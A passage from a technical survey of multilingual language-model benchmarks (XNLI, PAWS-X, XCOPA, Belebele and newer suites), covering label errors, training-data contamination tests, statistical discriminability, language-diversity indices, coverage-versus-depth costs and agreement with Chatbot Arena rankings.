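Wrong labels also make gaps between models look smaller. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, independently of the mistakes the models make, the observed gap on a two-option test is 1 − 2*e* times the real one. With three options, it is 1 − 1.5*e* times the real one, provided a model's mistakes are spread evenly over the two wrong answers. At XCOPA's 2.4%, this hardly matters. In the study by Agrawal and colleagues, Urdu speakers disagreed with 40% of XNLI's labels. If all of those were label errors, a real difference of 10 points between two models would appear as 4.

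### Test items in the training data

A score can also be too high because the model was trained on the test items. All four test sets are public, and language models are trained on text collected from across the web. When Bandarkar and colleagues released Belebele, they acknowledged that its items might end up in training data, but judged that the benefits of an open dataset outweighed this risk.

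Some leaks are documented. For example, the instruction training of BLOOMz and Aya included PAWS-X data. BLOOMz was also trained on FLORES-200 translations, so its training data included Belebele's passages in several languages, though not the questions. Bandarkar and colleagues reported BLOOMz's Belebele scores but left them out of their analysis because they considered the comparison unfair. They kept GPT-3.5 in because they assumed it had not been trained on FLORES, though they could not check this.

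For most models, researchers have to infer a leak from the model's behaviour. Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, tested for leaks using the order of the items. If a dataset has no natural order, a model that has never seen it should assign the published order no higher probability than a random one. They took 5,000 items per dataset, split them into 48 parts, and compared the published order of each part with 768 random orders. They counted a dataset as contaminated if the *p*-value was below 1/769, or 0.0013.

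Seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters all failed on XNLI, and all except Aya 23 also failed on PAWS-X and XCOPA. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) had earlier run the same test on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. All three failed on PAWS-X and XCOPA, but none failed on XNLI.

The order test can miss a leak or report one that didn't happen. Instruction-tuning data is usually shuffled, which would hide a leak, so Aya 23's clean result on PAWS-X is weak evidence. False alarms can occur when a dataset has a natural order. FLORES contains consecutive sentences from the same articles, and any good language model should assign a higher probability to their original order. XNLI's published files list the three hypotheses for a premise together, which could have a similar effect, though the test found no sign of a leak on XNLI for the three older models.

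*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) added two other methods and tried them on seven recent models. In STAMP, a large language model writes nine paraphrases of each item, and the researchers test whether the tested model does better on the original wording. In the Data Contamination Quiz (DCQ), the model must pick the original from among four versions with some words replaced by synonyms. The table combines their results with those of the order test.

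| Dataset | Order test: models flagged | STAMP: model–language pairs flagged | DCQ: originals recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | 9 of 10 | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| XCOPA | 9 of 10 | – | – |
| XNLI | 7 of 10 | – | – |
| FLORES | 7 of 7 | 1.2% | – |

About 5% of pairs would fail STAMP by chance, and guessing gives 20% on DCQ. PAWS-X is therefore suspect by all three methods. FLORES fails the order test with every model but passes STAMP, which fits the explanation that its sentences have a natural order. This is mildly reassuring for Belebele, though none of these studies tested it directly.

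Both newer methods rely on text written by another model. That text is worse in low-resource languages, so finding no contamination there may only mean that the test was weak. DCQ's prompt also names the dataset. When Uppadhyay and colleagues changed the name but kept the items identical, recognition changed by 1 point for one model and by 23 for another. PAWS-X may be difficult for STAMP because its sentence pairs are supposed to share nearly all their words, and paraphrasing could change how hard they are.

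None of these methods measures how much a leak raised the score. The order test flagged XNLI and XCOPA in Llama 3.1 8B, but the version that Elshabrawy and colleagues trained on other tasks scored only 44.4% on XNLI and 60.3% on XCOPA. Any exposure to the test files had evidently not enabled it to answer in the evaluation's format. A model trained on the items in that format could gain much more, including in other languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on English test items also scored higher on the translations.

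Developers could settle many of these questions by checking their own training data. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that developers reported testing for contamination in only three.

### Which tests separate models

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *P-MMEVAL*, checked eleven multilingual datasets before building a new suite. They reasoned that a useful test should at least distinguish a small model from one about ten times larger in the same series. For each dataset, they ran three such pairs on up to 250 items per language, in English and four other languages. They then applied a paired t-test to the scores by language:

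*t* = *d̄* / (*s* / √*m*)

Here *d̄* is the average difference between the two models, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences across languages, and *m* is the number of languages. A dataset passed if *p* was below 0.01 for all three pairs.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Mistral Nemo and Large | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 0.0055 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 | Yes |
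| XCOPA | 0.0070 | 0.0110 | 0.0014 | No |
| PAWS-X | 0.5794 | 0.0170 | 0.0008 | No |

Only XNLI, a translated version of HellaSwag and FLORES-200 passed. Belebele was not among the candidates.

XCOPA's failure means little, because it missed the threshold by 0.001 on one pair. PAWS-X's failure is more serious, because its *p*-value for the Qwen models shows no sign of a difference between them. Both models may have scored close to the ceiling, or the smaller one may have seen the data in training. The *p*-values can't show which explanation is right.

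The test also wrongly treats the languages as independent measurements, even though they contain the same items. If the 250 items happen to favour one model, they will tend to favour it in every language. The differences will then be large and consistent, and the *p*-value will be too low.

Penedo and colleagues selected nearly the opposite set, including XCOPA and Belebele but not XNLI. The two results are compatible, because Penedo and colleagues tested small base models that could not follow an instruction, while Zhang, Wan and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models a description of the three labels. Which test is useful depends on the models and how they are prompted.

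### Scores on XNLI and XCOPA

Zhang, Wan and colleagues chose XNLI, cut it to 120 items in each of ten languages, and tested a wider range of models, with English instructions and no solved examples.

| Model | XNLI |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.5% |

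The small Llama model is clearly behind, but the last five are within 4.3 points of one another. If the correlation were the same as in MGSM, the 1,200 items would give about as much information as 340 independent ones, and each score would have an interval of roughly ±5 points. A paired comparison would be more precise, but the ranking at the top is still uncertain.

These models levelled off well below the 85% that annotators reached, so they still had room to improve on the test. The format again seems to be part of the reason. Solved examples in the test language raised the open models' average XNLI accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1%, a bigger difference than most of the gaps in the table. Some very small models scored below the 33.3% chance level, as low as 22.3%. Zhang, Wan and colleagues attribute below-chance scores in other small models to replies from which their program couldn't extract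 an answer.

XCOPA is closer to its limit. In *When Languages Disagree*, Fu and Lu (2026) showed models one option at a time, equally likely to be right or wrong, and asked whether it was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 85.5% correctly and GPT-4.1 82.8%. This is harder than the original task because the model can't compare the options. Under signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgements, these results would correspond to about 93% and 91% with both options visible. Both models would then be only a few points below a careful reader, and the test's margin of error is also a few points.

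### Belebele by language group

Of the four benchmarks, developers still commonly report only Belebele, and its usefulness now depends on the language. In 2024, GPT-4o's English score was already only about 15 questions below the human estimate, a gap that sampling error alone could explain.

In the wider group of European languages, the test could still show large improvements in mid-sized models this year. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) reports an average of 83.0% over 28 European variants, against 68.7% for the previous version. Even if the 28 translations gave no more information than a single set of 900 questions, this 14-point gap would be about four times the margin of error.

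For the remaining languages, current scores are harder to interpret because developers choose which languages to include. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers 80 of the 122 variants and excludes the 42 for which the developers had not optimised the model, which are probably the ones with the most room for improvement. An average over the 80 can't be compared with one over all 122, or with Bielik's over 28. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a model report from October, also uses Belebele, but many developers publish no comparable results. In the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 35% of the releases had no results on any multilingual dataset.

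## More languages or deeper tests

XNLI, PAWS-X and XCOPA together cover 23 languages, but 14 of these are in only one of the three.

| Included in | Languages |
|---|---|
| All three | English, Chinese |
| XNLI and PAWS-X | French, German, Spanish |
| XNLI and XCOPA | Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Vietnamese |
| XNLI only | Arabic, Bulgarian, Greek, Hindi, Russian, Urdu |
| PAWS-X only | Japanese, Korean |
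| XCOPA only | Estonian, Haitian Creole, Indonesian, Italian, Quechua, Tamil |

Apart from English, Chinese is the only language in which one can compare a model's results on XNLI, XCOPA and PAWS-X. English counts for XCOPA only because the original COPA is in English. Belebele includes all but Quechua of the 23 languages these three tests cover.

The gaps cause trouble when someone averages scores by language. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, collected 1,364 published scores of 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets. Among these datasets, Haitian Creole appears only in XCOPA, which is easy for strong models, so a simple average ranks it among the ten best-served languages. To correct for this, they split each score *s* into parts:

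*s* = *μ* + *α*(language) + *β*(task) + *u*(model) + *ε*

Here *μ* is a constant, *β* accounts for how easy the task is, and *ε* is the residual. After this correction, Haitian Creole falls to 34th place. The formula assumes that a language is equally hard, relative to other languages, on every task. Nobody can check this assumption for Haitian Creole from these data, because all its scores come from one test.

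### Measuring how varied the languages are

The *XCOPA* researchers chose their languages for variety, and proposed three indices to measure it.

- **Typology.** The researchers took 103 yes/no features of languages from a database. If a share *p* of the languages has a feature, its entropy is *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is 1 when half the languages have the feature and 0 when all or none do. The index is the average over the 103 features.
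- **Family.** This is the number of language families divided by the number of languages.
- **Geography.** With *q*ₖ for the share of the languages that come from area *k*, the index is −Σₖ *q*ₖ log₂ *q*ₖ. The six areas are Africa, Australia, Eurasia, North America, South America and Papunesia (roughly, the islands between Sumatra and Polynesia).

The table compares XCOPA with five other datasets. TyDiQA, XQuAD and MLQA are question-answering tests.

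| Dataset | Typology | Family | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 0.41 | 1 | 1.67 |
| TyDiQA | 0.41 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| XNLI | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| XQuAD | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0 |
| MLQA | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0 |
| PAWS-X | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0 |

XCOPA and XNLI differ little in typology but a great deal in geography. Seven of XCOPA's languages come from Eurasia and one each from Africa, Papunesia, North America and South America, which gives it a score of 1.67 on the geography index. XNLI's only language from outside Eurasia is Swahili, and PAWS-X has none. The printed scores can be reproduced only with base-2 logarithms, which make the index's maximum 2.58. The paper gives the maximum as ln 6, or 1.79, which would make XCOPA's languages look almost evenly spread over the world.

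The family index is a poor way to compare lists of different lengths. PAWS-X scores higher than XNLI, although its translated languages come from four families and XNLI's come from seven. Adding French to a list that already has Spanish lowers the index, even though it makes the test broader. Belebele would score below 0.25, although it includes every PAWS-X language and over a hundred more. The index makes more sense for choosing languages when the budget covers a fixed number of translations, such as eleven.

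The score also depends on who classifies the languages. XCOPA puts Haitian Creole in its own family, "Creole", while Bandarkar and colleagues list it with the Atlantic-Congo languages of Africa. Most of its vocabulary comes from French, so one could also group it with Italian, and XCOPA would then lose its perfect score.

The usual alternative to sampling for variety is to choose languages with plenty of digital text. XCOPA argues that these languages come from a few families and regions, so what a model learns in one carries over to the others and the average score comes out too high. Sampling for variety deliberately includes outliers such as Quechua, so the average better measures how well a model handles unfamiliar languages.

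It is a weaker measure of the accuracy a typical user gets, because Quechua counts as much as Chinese. One language is also a small sample of a family. Swahili is the only language from Niger-Congo, which has well over a thousand.

### Belebele's 122 variants

Before Belebele, the popular multilingual tests of question answering, inference and summarisation together covered only around 30 languages, by Bandarkar and colleagues' count. Belebele covers 115 languages in 29 scripts, and for many of them it was the first test of language understanding. One of these is Bambara, a language spoken in Mali, and the benchmark is named after its word for "big".

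Belebele includes Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Nepali, Sinhala and Modern Standard Arabic in both their own scripts and Latin letters, and Chinese in simplified and traditional characters. It also covers Egyptian, Moroccan, Najdi, Mesopotamian and North Levantine Arabic, which brings Arabic to seven versions, compared with one in XNLI. These regional varieties are useful to include because people speak them at home and often type them.

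The paper counts 27 language families, but it treats branches of Indo-European such as Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan as separate families. Merging these branches, of which there are at least eight, leaves about 20 families. Guarani is the only indigenous language of the Americas in the list. A plain average over the 122 variants counts Arabic seven times and the indigenous languages of the Americas once, so averages by family or region are also worth reporting.

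### What a deeper test would add

Each of the four benchmarks tests one ability, using short texts and fixed answers. None requires the model to write in the language being tested, and hardly any items require knowledge that is common where that language is spoken but not in the United States.

People mostly use language models for tasks these benchmarks don't test. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted 10,000 user instructions in each of six languages, taken from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Writing tasks made up 30 to 45% in every language. The collections exist largely for research, so their users may not be typical, but even half that share would leave a large gap between what people use models for and what the benchmarks test.

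*BenchMAX* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on deeper tests. Its ten tasks cover six abilities: following instructions, reasoning, writing code, finding information in long documents, using software tools and translating. The documents run to 128,000 tokens, whereas a Belebele passage has about 80 words. The science questions are at graduate level. BenchMAX covers 17 languages, two more than XNLI and about a seventh as many as Belebele.

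### Why coverage and depth compete

The cost of a translated benchmark is roughly

*F* + *L* × *n* × *c*

where *F* is the cost of producing the English items, *L* is the number of languages, *n* is the number of items and *c* is the cost of putting one item into one more language. Benchmarks reach a hundred languages by keeping *n* × *c* very small.

*SIB-200* (Adelani, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduced the work of adding a language almost to zero. In this test, a model must identify which of seven topics a sentence is about. The sentences come from FLORES-200, which already had translations into about 200 languages. Four English speakers labelled 2,009 English sentences, and the researchers copied the labels to the other languages, producing a test in 205 languages. By the paper's estimate, the labelling took about 33 hours, or about a minute per sentence.

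Belebele also saved some translation work, because its passages needed no new translation. Translators still had to translate about 30 words of question and options per item, or some 27,000 words per language. Translating the passages too would have raised that to about 65,000.

BenchMAX has deeper tests but covers fewer languages. Excluding the long documents and the translation tasks, it has about 2,800 items. Three native speakers edited the machine translation of each item, so every new language requires nearly 8,500 edits.

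Deeper tasks also require translating the scoring criteria along with the question. One BenchMAX instruction asks for an advertisement that avoids the words "mileage" and "fuel". To check a reply in Chinese, the scoring program needs a list of the forbidden Chinese words. After ordinary machine translation, Huang and colleagues could automatically recover only 68% of such keywords. When they put special symbols around the keywords before translating, and used a different symbol where the first failed, they recovered 90 to 95% in the four languages they tested.

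Money alone isn't enough, because some languages have few people who can do the work, and machine translation saves the least work in those languages. In one part of *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge, native speakers corrected machine translations of English questions into 131 language varieties. They changed about 25 characters per item on average, but 274 in Ekpeye, a language of Nigeria, where the translator was presumably writing most items from scratch.

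Covering more languages also limits what a parallel test can include, because a question that doesn't work in a few languages has to be dropped from all of them, even if it would be a good question in the rest. *Global PIQA* had to drop a question about whether sugar melts or dissolves, because at least 25 of its languages use the same verb for both. Urhobo, also from Nigeria, has native words for only three colours, so the translator had to borrow words for blue and yellow. In total, *Global PIQA* kept 103 of 109 questions.

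### Why fixed answers spread furthest

A letter or a topic label is correct in every language at once. An open answer needs a reference answer in each language, or a speaker to judge it. Nguyen and colleagues gave this as their reason for staying with classification in 2026: question-answering sets typically cover at most 11 languages, while their classification data covered 65. The figure is a little low, since MKQA, one of their three examples, has 26, and the machine-written MultiWikiQA has more than 300. But the general pattern holds in the collection of tests that Luo and colleagues assembled for GlotEval. These are the widest tests in it for six types of task:

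| Task | Widest test | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a text | Taxi-1500 | 1,507 |
| Translation | Tatoeba | over 500 |
| Labelling names in a sentence | WikiANN | 282 |
| Creative writing | PolyWrite | 240 |
| Summarising news | XLSum | 44 |
| Knowledge questions | Global-MMLU | 42 |

Taxi-1500 covers so many languages because it classifies Bible verses, and the Bible exists in more languages than any other book. Translation tests extend easily to many languages despite having open answers, because the human translation needed to build the test also serves as the reference. Knowledge questions have fixed answers but cover only 42 languages. They are long and technical, so a fixed format alone doesn't make a test easy to extend to more languages.

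PolyWrite tests free writing in 240 languages, but GlotEval scores it only with self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's own texts resemble one another. Self-BLEU requires no reference or judge, but it doesn't measure whether a poem is any good, or even whether it is in the right language.

Scoring an open answer against a reference is harder than it sounds. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long documents, has two tasks with fixed answers and two in which the model writes a missing paragraph or a summary. For the written ones it uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference. If that series has *k* words, the reference *m* and the answer *n*, a common form of the score is

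2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), with *P* = *k*/*n* and *R* = *k*/*m*

Suppose the reference is "She lost her appetite". The answer "She lost her keys" shares three of four words and gets a word-overlap score of 0.75. "The girl no longer wanted to eat" means the same as the reference and scores 0. The problem is worse in Finnish, where word endings change, and in Thai, where there are no spaces between words and the score also depends on how a program splits the text.

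MGAL adds a language model as judge for the paragraph task, which avoids the problem with wording but introduces the judge's weaknesses. Fu and Lu gave a model with 7 billion parameters the same question and answer in several languages and asked whether the answer was correct. Its verdicts often changed with the language. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 on a set of academic questions and 0.20 on Belebele. A bigger judge should do better, but these were short answers known to be right or wrong, and a judge has less to base its verdict on with a paragraph of free writing.

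### Can a simple test stand in for the others?

If scores on different tests rose and fell together, one inexpensive test in 122 languages would be enough. The best evidence that they do is the correlation of 0.85 between Belebele and XNLI, which Bandarkar and colleagues calculated from 45 pairs of scores. At that correlation, scores on one test account for about 72% of the variation in scores on the other.

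The evidence for this correlation is weaker than it looks, because the pairs come from three encoders in 15 languages, and the encoders' scores in any one language are not independent. If only the 15 languages count as separate observations, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.60 to 0.95. The three encoders share an architecture and a collection of training text, and their average Belebele scores differed by at most 1.3 points in this comparison. The correlation must therefore come mostly from differences between languages, since all three encoders do well in English and worse in Swahili on both tests. It can't show whether XNLI would rank very different models correctly, and it doesn't cover the hundred languages in Belebele that XNLI lacks.

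Generative models' results can differ sharply between tasks. The table compares the scores of two models of similar size on BenchMAX, averaged over its 17 languages. The first was built for multilingual use, and the second is a Qwen model trained to imitate a reasoning model. The translation row measures overlap with a reference translation, and the other rows are percentages.

| Task | Aya Expanse 8B | R1-Distill-Qwen2.5 7B |
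|---|---|---|
| Completing code | 33.8 | 69.3 |
| Mathematics | 50.8 | 56.1 |
| Following instructions, checked by rules | 51.2 | 46.7 |
| Using tools | 41.1 | 27.7 |
| Translating from English | 21.5 | 6.8 |

The bottom row does not predict the top one. Larger models show a smaller mismatch. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 72B beat Llama 3.1 70B by about 13 points on XStoryCloze but lost by about nine on MGSM, the multilingual mathematics test, in results taken from another suite.

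A simple test is still informative when a model fails it. A model that can't answer Belebele's questions in Khmer is unlikely to follow complicated instructions in Khmer. Passing is weaker evidence that a model can do harder tasks, because they may require skills the simple test doesn't measure.

*Global PIQA* has two parts, one translated and kept free of cultural references, the other written separately in each language. In Lingala, a major language of the two Congos, the best model scored 92% on the translated part and 72% on the local one. The gap is bigger than it looks, because the translated questions have four options and the local ones two. Rescaling each score to (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) gives 0.89 and 0.44. The researchers read such drops as a sign of weak cultural knowledge despite a good command of the language. That is plausible, but each score rests on only about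 100 questions, and the local questions may be harder in Lingala than in other languages.

### Benchmarks that make other choices

Several newer benchmarks balance language coverage and depth differently. INCLUDE contains questions on regional knowledge, mostly from local exams. MMLU-ProX translates a difficult English test of academic knowledge. CaLMQA requires long answers to questions about local culture. *CineSubBench* (2026), a test built on film subtitles, cites CaLMQA among its predecessors.

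| Benchmark | Languages | What it tests | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIB-200 | 205 | Topic of a sentence | One of seven labels |
| *Global PIQA*, local part | 136 | Everyday and cultural knowledge | Two options |
| *Global PIQA*, translated part | 131 | Everyday physical reasoning | Four options |
| INCLUDE | 44 | Regional knowledge | Multiple choice |
| MMLU-ProX | 29 | Academic knowledge and reasoning | Up to ten options |
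| CaLMQA | 23 | Questions about local culture | Long written answers |
| BenchMAX | 17 | Six abilities, from coding to translation | Mostly written answers or code |

Benchmarks cover steadily fewer languages as their tasks get harder or their answers more open-ended. Machine translation can offset this, and has extended XNLI and XCOPA to 198 languages, with some loss of reliability.

SIB-200 shows that the tests covering the most languages may require little of a model. Adelani and colleagues trained a small network separately in each language, using only words and short word sequences as input, and it averaged 62.8%. GPT-4, prompted without examples, averaged 48.7%. In English, GPT-4 scored 76.6%, while a fine-tuned XLM-R scored 92.1%.

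GPT-4 could surely tell what an English sentence was about, but the labels are again conventions. One sentence, about the heart's role in circulating blood, split the annotators two against two between science and health, and their overall agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.44. XLM-R could learn the annotators' habits from 701 labelled sentences, while GPT-4 had none. Adelani and colleagues conclude that transfer from English works much better than prompting for many languages, but the comparison is as uneven as the one between XLM-R and XGLM on XNLI. The labels can't fully explain GPT-4's score of 10.1% in the Nilotic languages of East Africa, however. That is below the 14% expected from guessing, so GPT-4 clearly had trouble with the language or with answering at all.

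*Global PIQA* is the most interesting attempt to cover many languages with local content. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote or checked questions in languages they knew, in return for co-authorship rather than pay. They chose their own topics, and one group spent a month adapting sentences they had heard from family and friends. Some groups let a language model draft questions, but it tended to produce easy, generic ones, and one group kept only 14.6% of the drafts. About 60% of the final local questions refer to things such as regional dishes, holidays or customs.

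The benchmark was also designed with generative models in mind, so its questions work both in the cloze formulation, with per-byte scoring, and in free generation. Where they had enough questions, the researchers removed those whose two options differed much in length, which addresses one problem with the cloze formulation.

Because each language has only 100 questions, a score of 80% in one language has a margin of ±7.8 points, three times Belebele's. The average over all languages is more precise, especially in the local part. Its 13,600 questions are not translations of one another, so for this fixed set of languages the average has a margin of only about ±0.7 points. The margin for the translated part would be about ±4 points if its versions are as closely correlated as those of MGSM. The local part is therefore better for comparing two models overall, and the translated part is better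 for comparing two languages.

Some commercial models averaged over 90% on both parts. The best open model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 88.1% on the translated part in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. No model scored above 33% in Ekpeye, where guessing would score 25%. A test of everyday knowledge can look nearly solved on average even when models do little better than guessing in some languages, and this is only visible if the test covers many languages.

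### What two thousand papers tested

Wu and colleagues identified 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that introduced or contained multilingual benchmarks, leaving out English-only benchmarks, translation tests and tests involving images. English was still the most common language, with nearly 1,000 appearances, followed by Chinese, Spanish, French and German.

Most of the papers (66.5%) dealt with tasks that have fixed answers, such as classification, while 23.5% dealt with text generation and 10% with both. News supplied 17% of the material and social media 13.3%, while health supplied 4.5% and law 3.8%. Given these shares, and that 30 to 45% of user requests involve writing, researchers seem to test what is easy to collect and score.

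Of the benchmarks, 61.4% used text originally written in the language they test, and only 13.2% used human translation. *Global PIQA* says that nearly all prominent multilingual benchmarks are translated from English. Both can be true because the well-known benchmarks that cover many languages are mostly translated, while a dataset of Hindi tweets or German news covers few languages and needs no translation.

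The survey estimates the total cost at more than $11 million, assuming ten cents per example, although its abstract gives a figure of tens of millions. Translating XCOPA cost 30 to 50 pence per item, not counting the cost of writing the items in English, so the true cost of carefully made tests is probably several times higher. For data that researchers scraped and labelled automatically, ten cents may be too high.

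Wu and colleagues also asked whether benchmarks agree with people's judgement of models. They ranked 30 models by their scores on each of eight tests, and compared this with the ranking in Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. With *d* for the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* for the number of models, the rank correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

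The table shows five of the tests. ARC contains school science questions, and the researchers used a machine-translated version of it. In XQuAD, the model finds answers in a passage, and Global-MMLU contains exam questions.

| Test | Chinese | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| ARC | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Global-MMLU | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
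| XNLI | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| XQuAD | 0.11 | – | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

XNLI scores match the Arena ranking poorly, which fits the earlier finding that prompted XNLI scores don't reliably rise with model size. Arena users also vote on style and helpfulness, so even a perfect test of inference might not match their ranking. Still, XNLI scores would be of little help in choosing a chatbot for French speakers.

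Wu and colleagues suggest that mathematics and science do well because translation errors affect them less. HellaSwag counts against this explanation, since it tests common sense and a machine translation of it still reached correlations of 0.68 to 0.81. A benchmark's difficulty, or how well its format suits generative models, may matter more.

The survey's best-known result, that local tests match human judgement better than translated ones, rests on one test in one language. CMMLU, a collection of questions from Chinese exams, had a correlation of 0.68 with the Chinese votes, against 0.47 and 0.49 for two Chinese translations of the English exam test MMLU. With 30 models, the 95% interval around 0.68 runs from about 0.43 to 0.84, which includes both lower figures. The machine-translated ARC had a higher correlation than CMMLU, at 0.82. There are other good reasons to write tests locally,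 but these correlations suggest that the choice of task matters at least as much as where the questions come from.
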